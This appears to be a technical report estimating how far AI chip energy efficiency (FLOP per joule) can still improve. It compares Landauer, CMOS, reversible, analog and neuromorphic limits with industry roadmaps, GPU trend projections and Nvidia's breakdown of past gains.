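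| Cause | Landauer-based ceiling | CMOS model | Factor | OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy margin for reliable bits | 3.3 × 10⁻²¹ J per erasure | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ J per switch | 52 | 1.7 |
| Events per operation | 5 erasures | 300 switches | 60 | 1.8 |
| Wires | No energy | Slightly more energy than the transistors | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Averaging over uncertain parameters | None | Mean is half the midpoint result | 2.0 | 0.3 |

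Any device, whatever its material, needs an energy margin to protect its bits from thermal noise. A better transistor cannot remove this margin as long as the computer turns all of each signal's energy into heat. To use less energy than the margin requires, the computer would have to tolerate errors or recover the signal's energy.

Better devices and circuits could do more to reduce the number of events. The 300 switches include control circuits and other overheads, and a new device might replace several transistors. However, some of the factor of 60 would remain in any irreversible computer built from ordinary logic gates. The gates and adders of the 4-bit multiplier in the CMOS model have 40 outputs in total, and the next multiplication overwrites them all. An ordinary circuit therefore erases up to 40 bits per multiplication, eight times the five in the table. To erase only five, the multiplier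 would have to clear its intermediate results reversibly. Reaching Forethought's figure, which it describes as a ballpark for the limits of non-reversible computing, would therefore take reversible logic inside each arithmetic unit.

Thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy lost in wires, so a new technology could in principle eliminate that loss. In the CMOS model, this would only double efficiency, because the transistors would still use as much energy as before. The gain would be larger in a real chip, where data also travels over long wires that the model leaves out.

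If wires used no energy and a 4-bit operation took 40 switches, each losing 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, an ideal irreversible computer could reach at most about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J. This rough ceiling is 30 times the CMOS ceiling and a four-hundredth of the Landauer-based one.

### Cannell's case for a much nearer limit

In *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell (2022) argued that conventional computers can avoid neither the energy margin nor the losses in wires. On this view, the GPUs of 2021 were only one to two orders of magnitude from their practical limit.

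The argument uses the same reliability requirement as Frank's, about 1 electronvolt per bit. At a tenth of that energy, a bit is in the wrong state about 1% of the time. According to Cannell, a 2021 GPU moved a few hundred electrons per switch and used roughly 100 times the power it would need with single-electron transistors.

The energy lost in wires further reduces the possible gain. Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit along and lose the minimum bit energy at every step. This gives about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre at 1 volt, or 10 at 0.1 volts with complex error correction. Real wires use similar amounts, which Cannell takes as support for the model. If each transistor needs about ten wire segments, the possible gain falls from a factor of 100 to about 10.

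DaemonicSigil objected that physics does not require a computer to lose the whole energy of a signal. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat when the computer erases a bit, however reliable that bit was, and the rest is recoverable in principle. A bit can also travel any distance without using energy, as it would on a hard drive drifting through space. In a reply to the post, Cannell said that conventional computers do lose the whole signal energy and that the claim had only ever been about them, but accepted that the wording should have made this clear more often.

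Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, disputed the tile model itself in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). In his example, the voltage of a wire 100 micrometres long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. It rises along the entire wire at once, so no section copies a bit from its neighbour and there is no loss at each tile.

Byrnes attributes the actual losses to a voltage mismatch. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal of about 0.7 millivolts would stand out from the noise in a wire. The energy used is proportional to the square of the voltage (CV²), so running wires at the transistor's voltage uses about six orders of magnitude more energy than necessary. Engineers could avoid this with microscopic converters that raise the voltage at each transistor, or with mechanical, tunnelling or magnetic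 switches that work at lower voltages. Byrnes thinks several of these ideas are physically sound but does not expect chipmakers to adopt them soon.

Byrnes has the better argument about wires. With today's capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre, the ordinary CV² formula gives 8 femtojoules per millimetre at 0.2 volts, slightly below the tile model's minimum. But reducing wire losses by six orders of magnitude would not raise a chip's efficiency by nearly as much, because the transistors would still use energy.

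Cannell's practical conclusion, that a gain of 10 to 100 times remains, also holds without the tile model. It applies to an irreversible chip that performs the same logic at the same speed, so it excludes savings from shorter numbers and simpler circuits. That estimate is at least as large as the factor of eight that Frank and Edwards allow for conventional circuits. Cannell says reversible computers could exceed this range.

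### How reversible logic escapes the limit

An ordinary AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four input pairs, so a 0 isn't enough to identify which pair went in. A reversible gate has enough extra outputs to identify its inputs. Because it erases no information, the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the heat it releases.

The extra outputs pile up during a long calculation, and deleting them would use the energy that keeping them had saved. Charles Bennett found the solution in 1973, as Works in Progress' *Computers of the future* recounts. The computer calculates the answer, copies it, and then runs every step of the calculation backwards until the memory that held the intermediate results is back in its initial state. This roughly doubles the number of steps, and the computer has to store the intermediate results until it undoes them.

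Logical reversibility saves little by itself, because a conventional circuit would still lose CV² each time it charged and discharged a wire. The circuit also has to be adiabatic, which means that the supply voltage rises and falls gradually and only a small voltage drop develops across each transistor. If a circuit has resistance R and capacitance C, and the voltage takes a time T much longer than RC to rise, the loss is about

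CV² × RC/T

A resonator supplies these ramps and then recovers most of the energy, so the signals can stay strong enough to be reliable without losing much of it. Adiabatic reversible logic can therefore reduce the energy margin as well as avoid the Landauer limit.

### What it costs in speed and area

The formula also shows the main disadvantage: saving energy requires slower operation. FirstPrinciples quotes Hannah Earley, a cofounder of the London company Vaire Computing, as saying that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. This is true of the energy used per second, because each operation takes half as much energy and the chip performs half as many of them. Two such chips together match the original throughput at half the power.

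Running chips more slowly to save energy is not worthwhile at present prices. Halving an H100's power this way would save about $1,500 in electricity over five years but require a second chip costing $30,000. A hundredfold energy saving from slower operation alone would take a hundred times as many chips. Slower chips produce less heat, so designers could stack them more densely, but the extra silicon would still cost money.

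Leakage limits how much energy slowing down can save. Resistive losses fall as the ramps get longer, but the transistors leak for more time during each operation. Total loss is lowest at the speed where the two losses are about equal. In an online comment under the name mikepfrank, Michael Frank estimated that the greatest possible energy saving is a factor of about the square root of the ratio between a transistor's on-current and its off-current. A ratio of a million would allow a saving of a factor of about 1,000.

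Frank's research at Sandia suggested a possible gain of up to 4,000 times over traditional approaches, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Reversible computing breakthroughs could reduce AI energy consumption x4000 fold* (2025). Under Frank's square-root rule, that gain would require a current ratio of about 16 million. A 4,000-fold gain over the H100 (3.6 OOMs) would be about 20 times the CMOS ceiling but far below the Landauer-based one. Forethought gives no figure for reversible computing but says it could conceivably exceed Forethought's own ceiling.

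Reversible circuits also need more parts. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for adiabatic chips, lists extra input lines, unwanted outputs that the circuit must keep, and steps that undo intermediate results. For each circuit, the tool compares this overhead with the energy saved, because the saving does not always justify it. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* lists the drawbacks as slightly more silicon area and a lower top frequency. That can be true of a single chip, but it omits the additional chips needed to restore the original speed.

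Errors are another problem for reversible computers. Conventional logic restores every signal to a clean 0 or 1 at each step and discards the noise as heat. In a summary in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), Cannell argues that reversible machines lack this automatic correction, so noise builds up until the computer uses energy to erase it.

### Measured energy recovery

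Vaire has measured energy recovery on Ice River, a test chip that combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator. In August 2025 the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

Vaire describes such results with a recovery factor R, the energy the logic uses in a cycle divided by the energy it loses as heat. A conventional chip has an R of 1, and the share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/R. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which summarises an EE Times report, gives an R of 1.41 for Ice River's adder and 1.77 for a simple capacitor array, at 500 megahertz. These values correspond to savings of 29% and 44%, so the 30% figure probably refers to the adder.

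Both results fell short of the 50% that simulations had suggested before the test, as reported in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*. Vaire had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple, and it used a 22-nanometre process much older than the H100's. Even so, a factor of 1.41 is only about what conventional AI chips gain in a year. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

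Simulations show somewhat larger gains. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, simulated adiabatic circuits in a 16-nanometre process. Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than conventional ones, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) identifies some of the obstacles to larger savings. Transistors lose energy near the voltage at which they turn on, the circuits charge some outputs unnecessarily, and complex gates lose more energy than simple ones. The highest recent figure is calculated rather than measured. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) finds through circuit analysis that a different design could recycle 29/30 of its energy in each clock cycle, a gain of 1.5 OOMs before accounting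 for any loss of speed.

### Analog and neuromorphic hardware

Analog chips represent numbers with continuous quantities such as current or charge. Passing a current through a resistor can perform a multiplication, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so a few components can replace a large digital circuit. This can reduce the number of switches per operation, which is the largest contributor to the gap between the two ceilings.

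Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for hardware beyond digital CMOS. They describe this as 100 to 10,000 times below the 10 to 100 picojoules that current systems use. An analog scheme with two transistors and one capacitor falls within the target range, but only for the device that performs a single multiply-and-add. That device uses about 70 times less energy than digital logic does for the same step, comparing the middle of each range. A similar gain across a whole system would also require more efficient memory, data movement and cooling.

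The target range also overlaps with what conventional chips might achieve. At the CMOS ceiling, an 8-bit multiply-and-add would use about 1.7 femtojoules, near the bottom of that range.

Analog circuits are most attractive at low precision. They represent a number by many charge carriers, whose random fluctuations make the result less precise. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit multiplication needs about 100,000 carriers. At 0.1 electronvolts each, they use 1.6 femtojoules, about twice the energy of an 8-bit operation at the CMOS ceiling. Each additional bit requires roughly four times as many carriers. A 4-bit multiplication would therefore use only about 6 attojoules, one thirtieth of the energy of a 4-bit operation at the CMOS ceiling, not counting the energy used by wires or by the circuits that convert between analog and digital signals.

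Neuromorphic chips, which borrow features of the brain such as keeping memory next to computation, may use digital circuits, analog circuits or both. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* projects that hybrid classical designs, including analog and neuromorphic ones, could improve efficiency by 10 to 100 times over the next 10 to 20 years. The projection covers whole systems, but the review calls it approximate and does not derive it from a physical model. Its baseline is 28-nanometre CMOS in 2020, which was already an old process. Newer conventional chips have already achieved part of the projected gain, so it should not be added to estimates of how much chips can improve on the H100.

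Existing neuromorphic chips have a much smaller advantage. The same review lists 15 trillion operations per joule for Intel's digital Loihi 2, compared with 5.65 trillion for the H100. IBM's HERMES, which computes with analog memory cells, reaches 9.8 trillion in low-precision mode and 2.5 trillion in high-precision mode. These ratings are for whole chips and count different kinds of operation. HERMES also uses an older manufacturing process than the H100, so the comparison understates what its design could achieve.

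## Projections from transistor size and industry roadmaps

The ceilings described so far are based on the least energy that a device could use. Other forecasters take a feature that chipmakers have improved for decades, such as transistor size, and extend the trend to the smallest possible value. This method gives a date as well as a ceiling, but the ceiling is usually in operations per second or transistors per square millimetre, and converting either into FLOP/J requires further assumptions.

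### Epoch AI's model of GPU speed

In *Predicting GPU Performance*, Epoch AI fitted a model to data on 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021. The model predicts a GPU's peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). It leaves out tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication for neural networks on recent GPUs. Epoch AI started with 21 candidate features and found that two of them, the number of cores and the process size, predicted speed almost as well as a larger set did:

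log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Smaller transistors increase speed mainly by making room for more cores. Doubling the number of cores multiplies speed by 1.9. Halving the process size (the length in the name of a manufacturing process, such as "7-nanometre") multiplies speed by only 1.3 if the number of cores stays the same.

Epoch AI then extended both trends until they hit a limit. The hard minimum for process size is about 0.7 nanometres, the width of the thinnest part of a transistor that researchers built in 2020. Epoch AI's median estimate of the limit is 1.5 nanometres, with most of the probability below 3. Once transistors stop shrinking, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each one. Epoch AI estimated a limit for this too, with a median of about 1.35 million transistors per core. The lowest number in its data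 was 600,000, and the lowest for a GPU used in machine learning was about 2.4 million.

In the simulations, the median date at which transistors stop shrinking is 2030, and the median date at which designers can add no more cores is 2033. Speed levels off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

This plateau depends on historical trends as well as on physics. When Epoch AI repeated the projection for the median GPU instead of the fastest ones, the plateau rose to between 3 × 10¹⁴ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and was reached between 2032 and 2044. Both projections use the same physical limits, but they differ because the speed of the median GPU doubled every 2.34 years, against 2.69 years for the fastest GPUs. Epoch AI has more confidence in the lower plateau.

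Epoch AI also gives the plateau as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, assuming constant prices and three years of use. This seems to be a mistake, because a chip running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s performs about 10²² operations in three years. The figures are therefore operations per GPU, and would have to be divided by the GPU's price in dollars to give operations per dollar.

### How the forecast compares with recent chips

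GPUs have already passed the bottom of the predicted range. Nvidia rates the RTX 5090, a gaming card from January 2025, at about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ FP32 operations per second without tensor cores. AMD rates its AI chips higher, at 1.63 × 10¹⁴ for the MI300X of 2023 and 1.57 × 10¹⁴ for the MI355X of 2025. Since chipmakers are still introducing smaller processes, predicting a plateau at 10¹⁴ was too pessimistic. The upper end of the range remains plausible. If speed kept doubling every 2.69 years from the RTX 5090's level, it would reach about 8 × 10¹⁴ by early 2033.

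The RTX 5090 is also faster than the fitted equation implies. For 21,760 cores and a 5-nanometre process, the equation gives about 6 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Each core can do two operations per clock cycle, so that speed corresponds to a clock of 1.4 gigahertz, but the card runs at about 2.4 gigahertz. Epoch AI left clock speed out of the equation because it had barely increased for many years.

Tensor cores are a more serious omission for AI. The H100 performs about 6.7 × 10¹³ FP32 operations per second without them and about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second with them, about 15 times as many, because of specialised circuits and shorter numbers. The FP32 trend has also become misleading. AMD rates the MI355X as slightly slower than its predecessor at FP32, although it is much faster at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

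The model does not cover energy either. Nvidia's RTX 5090 is about three times as fast in FP32 as its RTX 3090 of 2020, but it draws 575 watts instead of 350, so FLOP/J rose only about 1.8-fold in more than four years. The plateau is 1.5 to 15 times the H100's FP32 rating, but FLOP/J would rise by the same factor only if power stayed at the H100's 700 watts.

Epoch AI also notes that stacking circuits in three dimensions, or designing cores with fewer transistors than any in the data, could raise the plateau. The model assumes that miniaturisation continues at its historical pace and that software can spread its work over many more cores. If either assumption fails, useful performance will be lower than projected.

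### What the industry roadmaps project

Process size is poorly suited to estimating a physical limit because it no longer measures anything on the chip. Epoch AI acknowledged that the term seemed made up, but used it because it had closely followed the smallest dimension of real transistors. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* describes process-size names as marketing and recommends using gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring transistor gates) and cell height (the height of the standard blocks from which designers assemble logic) instead. Their product is a rough measure of the area that logic takes up.

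By these measurements, transistors are shrinking slowly. According to Epoch AI, the 2022 IEEE roadmap projected that gate pitch would fall only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and that this kind of shrinking would level off around 2028. IEEE's *IRDS Roadmap* page lists later versions, including a 2024 edition and a 2025 update.

A 2026 roadmap from imec, a microelectronics research centre that works with the main chipmakers, gives almost the same gate pitches. The table uses the figures in Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, and the last column shows the density gain they imply.

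| Process | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Density relative to 2 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | Current generation | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1.0 |
| 1.4 nm | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| 1 nm | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| 0.7 nm | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| 0.5 nm | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
| 0.3 nm | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 3.2 |

The process names will reach Epoch AI's hard minimum of 0.7 nanometres in 2033 and go well below it by 2038, while the gates will still be 39 nanometres apart. Applying an atomic limit to the names therefore gives the wrong date for the end of miniaturisation. Physical dimensions are shrinking much more slowly than the numbers in the names. A 3.2-fold gain in density over 12 years means a doubling about every seven years, compared with every 2.2 years until 2002, according to *Moore's Law, past and future*.

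Most of the remaining gain comes from shorter cells. Imec expects chipmakers to begin stacking the two types of transistor in CMOS logic on top of each other, instead of placing them side by side, in about 2033. Tom's Hardware notes that this will make cooling harder, because the heat per unit of area will rise with the number of transistors.

The ceiling on FLOP/J could be high even if miniaturisation is slow. The pessimistic end of the wire-length range in Ho and colleagues' model assumes a gate pitch of 38 nanometres. With that value and every other parameter at its midpoint, the model still allows about 160 times the H100's efficiency. Almost all of this gain would have to come from lower voltage, lower capacitance and less energy per switch. The IEEE roadmap, as Frank and Edwards read it, gives little reason to expect such reductions in the near term.

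### Transistor density with and without stacking

In 2021 a blogger known as Veedrac argued, more optimistically, that transistor density could still increase 20- to 100-fold. According to Epoch AI's summary, the increase depends on whether chipmakers can stack circuits with little overhead for wiring and power.

Veedrac's 20-fold figure, which doesn't depend on stacking, compares the IEEE roadmap's projection for 2028 of about a billion transistors per square millimetre with about 50 million on Nvidia's chips of 2020. That projection now looks at least a decade too early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate from TSMC's announcements that its 2-nanometre process fits at least 245 million transistors into a square millimetre. Applying imec's 3.2-fold gain to that figure gives about 800 million in 2038, or 16 times the density of the 2020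 chips. Even this ratio may be too high, because it compares a theoretical maximum with the density of a real product.

Stacking could go much further in principle. Veedrac described a block 3 centimetres square and 4 millimetres thick, with 100 layers of logic and about 100 trillion transistors. Flash memory already had 144 layers, but logic produces far more heat. If each transistor in the block used as much power as one in an H100, the block would draw about 875 kilowatts. Veedrac thought cooling channels inside the chip could remove heat even at high density, but they would not reduce the electricity bill. Extra transistors raise FLOP/J only indirectly, for example by shortening the wires to memory or allowing the same work at a lower clock speed and voltage.

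In *The pace of progress 4 years later*, Veedrac revisited the 2021 argument and wrote that four years was not quite long enough to test all of it.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's hardware estimate

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that AI able to do nearly all work for the same cost as human workers is very unlikely by 2043. Their hardware forecast extrapolates from Nvidia's data-centre systems and covers 15 years of progress, which leaves five years to manufacture the resulting chips in volume.

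They first break down the H100's speed advantage over the A100, which came out about three years earlier. The three gains in the table multiply to give the total increase of roughly 3.2-fold.

| Source of the gain | Factor | What they expect next |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors in the same space | 1.5 | Slower growth, as TSMC and the toolmaker ASML forecast |
| Higher clock speed | 1.4 | Very little, since clocks have stayed between 1 and 5 gigahertz since the mid-2000s |
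| More operations per transistor per clock cycle | 1.5 | Probably slower growth, but with wide uncertainty |

The system's price rose about 1.5-fold, so computation per dollar rose only 2.1-fold, or 27% a year. At that pace, it would rise about 38-fold over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect a 10- to 100-fold gain, mostly from better chip design. A 50% design improvement every three years would by itself contribute about sevenfold.

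They also think progress slowed between the two most recent generations, but the slowdown appears only because they count a feature that the older V100 lacked. By their figures, computation per dollar rose 4.1-fold from the V100 of 2017 to the A100, then 2.1-fold to the H100, while computation per watt rose 2.7-fold and then 1.8-fold. Their speeds for the A100 and H100 are doubled for skipping multiplications by zero, which the V100 could not do. Without that doubling, computation per dollar rose about 2.0-fold and then 2.1-fold, and computation per watt about 1.3-fold and then 1.8-fold. The 27% trend is unaffected because it compares two chips that both have the feature.

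Energy is the harder constraint in their view. They put electricity at about 10% of the lifetime cost of an A100. If hardware became almost free and chips used as much energy as before, the total cost could therefore fall only tenfold. A 100-fold fall would require each operation to use at most a tenth of the energy. They consider four ways to achieve the five-order-of-magnitude reduction in energy cost that they think human-level AI might need:

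- Cheaper electricity, even with nuclear fusion, has less than a 1% chance of delivering it.
- Transistors that use far less energy also have less than a 1% chance, because thermal physics limits how sharply a transistor can turn off and the alternatives in laboratories aim for a twofold gain.
- Using fewer transistors per operation could save about sevenfold at the recent pace, or perhaps 100-fold if progress accelerated. Lower clock speeds could add a factor of two or more.
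- AI that needs much less computation than the human brain could make up the rest, but this is a matter of software.

The low probabilities are for a gain of five orders of magnitude within 20 years. They do not contradict a CMOS ceiling 2.3 orders of magnitude above the H100, a limit with no specified date.

For computation per dollar, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assign these probabilities to the total improvement over the H100:

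| Improvement | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| About 10 times | 50% |
| About 100 times | 40% |
| About 1,000 times | 6% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% |

The geometric mean is about 36, close to their extrapolated factor of 38, so the distribution is mostly the same trend with uncertainty added. If computation per dollar instead grew at 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2023, it would increase by a factor of about 400 in 15 years, well into the range they considered unlikely.

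There is stronger evidence for ruling out a sudden replacement for the silicon transistor. Six major improvements in chipmaking took between 12 and 40 years to go from early prototype to mass production. Strained silicon, which stretches the crystal so that electrons move through it more easily, took the least time, and a new insulating material for the gate took the most. If that pattern holds, any technology that is widespread by the early 2040s probably exists in a laboratory already.

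### The 100-fold and 1,000-fold targets

According to Mamaluy and colleagues, a US Department of Energy roadmap aims to make microelectronics 100 times more energy-efficient within ten years and 1,000 times within twenty. The ten-year target requires gains of 58% a year, well above the recent 30% to 40% for AI chips. The twenty-year target requires 41% a year, about the top of that range, sustained for two decades.

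It is doubtful that conventional chips could achieve a 1,000-fold gain in FLOP/J over the H100, because that is at the top of the plausible range that Ho and colleagues give for CMOS. The goal would be easier to reach if it also counted savings in memory and the rest of the system.

The 1,000-fold goal in *AI+HW 2035*, the March 2026 roadmap by Chen and colleagues, is less demanding for chips than it sounds. They propose to reach it by multiplying three gains:

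10 (algorithms and models) × 20 (silicon) × 5 (the rest of the system) = 1,000

Improvements in AI models therefore account for a factor of ten, and hardware and systems for the other 100. A 20-fold gain over ten years is 35% a year, in line with the existing trend. It also includes better use of the chips. Chen and colleagues write that real deployments often run at only 5% to 20% utilisation, and they want at least 60%. Reaching 60% would by itself get 3 to 12 times as much work from each chip, though the energy saving would be smaller because busy chips draw more power than idle ones.

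Chen and colleagues have high confidence in a 100-fold gain in "intelligence per joule" within five years, and moderate confidence in a 1,000-fold gain within six to ten years. The five-year forecast relies much more on improvements outside the chip than on the chip itself. If chips improved by 40% a year, they would contribute a factor of 5.4, leaving a factor of about 19 to come from models, utilisation and the rest of the system. Progress towards either forecast will be hard to check because the paper does not specify a test or unit for intelligence.

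## Savings from number formats and specialised circuits

Most of the improvement in AI chips since 2012 came from computing with shorter numbers and from circuits designed to multiply matrices. Smaller transistors contributed only a small part. Chipmakers have already used up much of the savings from both shorter numbers and specialised circuits, so estimates of future improvement depend on which of the two they still include as a source of further savings.

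### How energy depends on the number of bits

The rule that energy grows with the square of the number of bits comes from the multiplier circuit, which pairs every bit of one number with every bit of the other. A 16-bit multiplier built like the 4-bit one in Ho and colleagues' model would need 256 AND gates instead of 16, with a similar increase in adders.

Floating-point numbers don't follow this rule exactly, because the chip multiplies only their significant digits and adds their exponents. An FP16 number has 11 significant bits and the usual FP4 number has two, so the number of AND gates falls from 121 to 4, a factor of 30 instead of 16. But chips usually add up the products in a longer format to avoid rounding errors, and that part of the circuit shrinks much less.

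A 4-bit number takes up a quarter of the memory and wires of a 16-bit number, so moving it takes a quarter of the energy. In an H100, 16-bit arithmetic uses about 150 of the 700 femtojoules that the chip uses for each operation. If the arithmetic energy falls with the square of the number of bits and the other 550 femtojoules fall in proportion to the number of bits, an 8-bit operation would use about 310 femtojoules and a 4-bit one about 150. Going from 16 bits to 4 would then cut the energy per operation by a factor of 4.8, much closer to the factor of 4 for moving data than to the factor of 16 for arithmetic.

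Nvidia's figures are consistent with this. On three of its chips, halving the precision doubles the speed, whereas the square rule would suggest a factor of four. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2024), rates the B200 at 10 petaFLOP/s (10¹⁶ operations per second) in FP8 and 20 in FP4. In earlier slides, he rates the H100 at 1 petaFLOP/s in FP16 and 2 in FP8. Even Nvidia's small test chip, designed for efficiency at 4 bits, does 1,024 multiply-adds per clock cycle with 4-bit numbers and 512 with 8-bit ones.

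### The headroom at 16, 8 and 4 bits

The 4-bit CMOS ceiling is about 3,400 times the H100's 16-bit efficiency. Adjusting for the difference in bit width with the square rule reduces the headroom to 207 times. If energy were instead proportional to the number of bits, the headroom would be about 840 times.

The figure of 207 is the possible improvement in chips that keep doing 16-bit arithmetic. The figure of 3,400 also includes the saving from switching to 4-bit numbers, so it applies only where a 4-bit operation can replace a 16-bit one. A forecaster who starts from 3,400 and adds a further gain for lower precision would count that gain twice.

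The table repeats the comparison for a newer chip and shorter formats. It uses dense ratings, which exclude the doubling from skipping zeros. The B200's figures are estimates from Epoch AI's comparison with the A100, based on the assumption that each halving of precision doubles the rate.

| Chip and format | Efficiency (FLOP/J) | Ceiling at the same precision | Headroom at the same precision | Distance to the 4-bit ceiling |
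|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP16 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 207 | 3,400 |
| H100, FP8 | 2.9 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 410 | 1,600 |
| B200, FP16 | 2.3 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 125 | 2,000 |
| B200, FP8 | 4.7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 250 | 1,000 |
| B200, FP4 | 9.4 × 10¹² | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 500 | 500 |

Moving from FP16 on an H100 to FP4 on a B200 gives six to seven times as many operations per joule. That reduces the original factor of 3,400 to about 500.

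The headroom at constant precision doubles each time the number of bits halves, because the efficiency limit rises fourfold while the chip's efficiency only doubles. Today's chips are therefore further from their calculated limit at 4 bits than at 16. Some of this extra headroom is probably not real, because the CMOS model leaves out most of the long wires that move numbers, and these wires matter more at 4 bits. The ratio of the energy used to move a number to the energy used for arithmetic is four times as high at 4 bits as at 16.

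### Where the gains since 2012 came from

Dally compares Nvidia's K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations per second, with the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion 4-bit ones if it can skip zeros. That is a 5,000-fold gain in speed. Energy efficiency rose 1,250-fold, so power per chip must have risen about fourfold. The slides attribute the gain in speed to five changes:

| Change | Factor, 2012–2024 |
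|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero (sparsity) | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

These factors multiply to 4,800, close to the measured total. They describe gains in speed, so they may not apply exactly to energy. For instance, doubling the chip's area also roughly doubles its power consumption.

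Shorter number formats have contributed the most, but their returns are already falling. An earlier version of the breakdown, in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), attributed a factor of 16 to the move from 32 bits to 8. That is a factor of four for each of the two halvings, as the square rule predicts. The latest halving, from 8 bits to 4, brought only a factor of two.

The second factor comes from spreading a fixed energy overhead over more work. Before a chip can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction, based on an old 45-nanometre process. The next table shows the overhead as a share of each instruction's total energy, calculated from these figures.

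| Instruction | Energy for the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-add | 1.5 pJ | 95% |
| Sum of four products | 6 pJ | 83% |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 110 pJ | 21% |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 160 pJ | 16% |

A 16-bit matrix instruction does as much arithmetic as about 70 separate multiply-adds but incurs the overhead only once. Tensor cores, which carry out these instructions, are the main reason GPUs became so much better at neural networks than at other work.

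The manufacturing process contributed only a factor of three in 12 years, or about 10% a year. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reaches a similarly low figure by modelling how long a chip spends on different kinds of work. For a typical language model, 64% of the running time is limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, 26% by how fast memory can deliver data, and 10% by delays.

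Moving the same design from 12 to 3 nanometres would make the arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many circuits fit in the same area and each runs about 2.2 times as fast. Delays improve less, by a factor of about 2.6 on a middling assumption. The speed of memory doesn't depend on the chip's process, so the model holds it constant. The overall gain is

1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 + 0.26/1) ≈ 2.9

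Three generations of Moore's law would usually be expected to give an eightfold gain. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would raise the result only to about 3.4-fold. Going from 7 to 3 nanometres gives a 1.45-fold gain.

The model's predictions are a little optimistic compared with real chips. It predicted that the A100 would run the language model BERT 2.3 times as fast as the V100, but the measured speedup was 2.1 times. For a recommendation system, it predicted a speedup of 1.8 times, but the measured speedup was 1.2 times.

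The article's scaling figures for power are even less encouraging than these gains in speed. According to them, a circuit needs 43% as much power at either 5 or 3 nanometres as it does at 12. Because the circuit is slightly faster at 3 nanometres than at 5, its energy per operation might still fall by about 12%.

### Which savings are left

Developers can halve precision only twice more, from 4 bits to one. At the present rate of a twofold gain per halving, that would give at most a fourfold gain, even if neural networks could work with one-bit numbers throughout. Under the square rule, the gain would be sixteenfold.

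Larger matrix instructions can save even less energy. If overhead is 16% of the energy, eliminating it would improve efficiency by a factor of 1.2. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), the proceedings of a November 2024 workshop, reports an overhead of under 10%. Larger chips raise speed but save energy only where they shorten the path between circuits that used to be on separate chips.

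Sparsity has more potential. Nvidia's chips can double their rated speed when a developer has set half of a network's weights to zero in a fixed pattern. Setting three quarters of the weights to zero could in principle double the speed again, and a chip could also skip zeros among the numbers that pass through the network. But it is difficult to keep the model accurate, and to find the nonzero numbers without using up the energy saved by skipping multiplications.

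Dally told the workshop that number formats and complex instructions were largely "mined out" and that the next gains would come from sparsity. When asked about other hardware innovations, he still saw some potential in number formats and in packing chips more tightly, but thought smaller transistors were unlikely to help. In his slides, he forecast another tenfold gain from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gave no date or breakdown. He also forecast a further 10- to 100-fold gain from software, through more efficient and specialised AI models.

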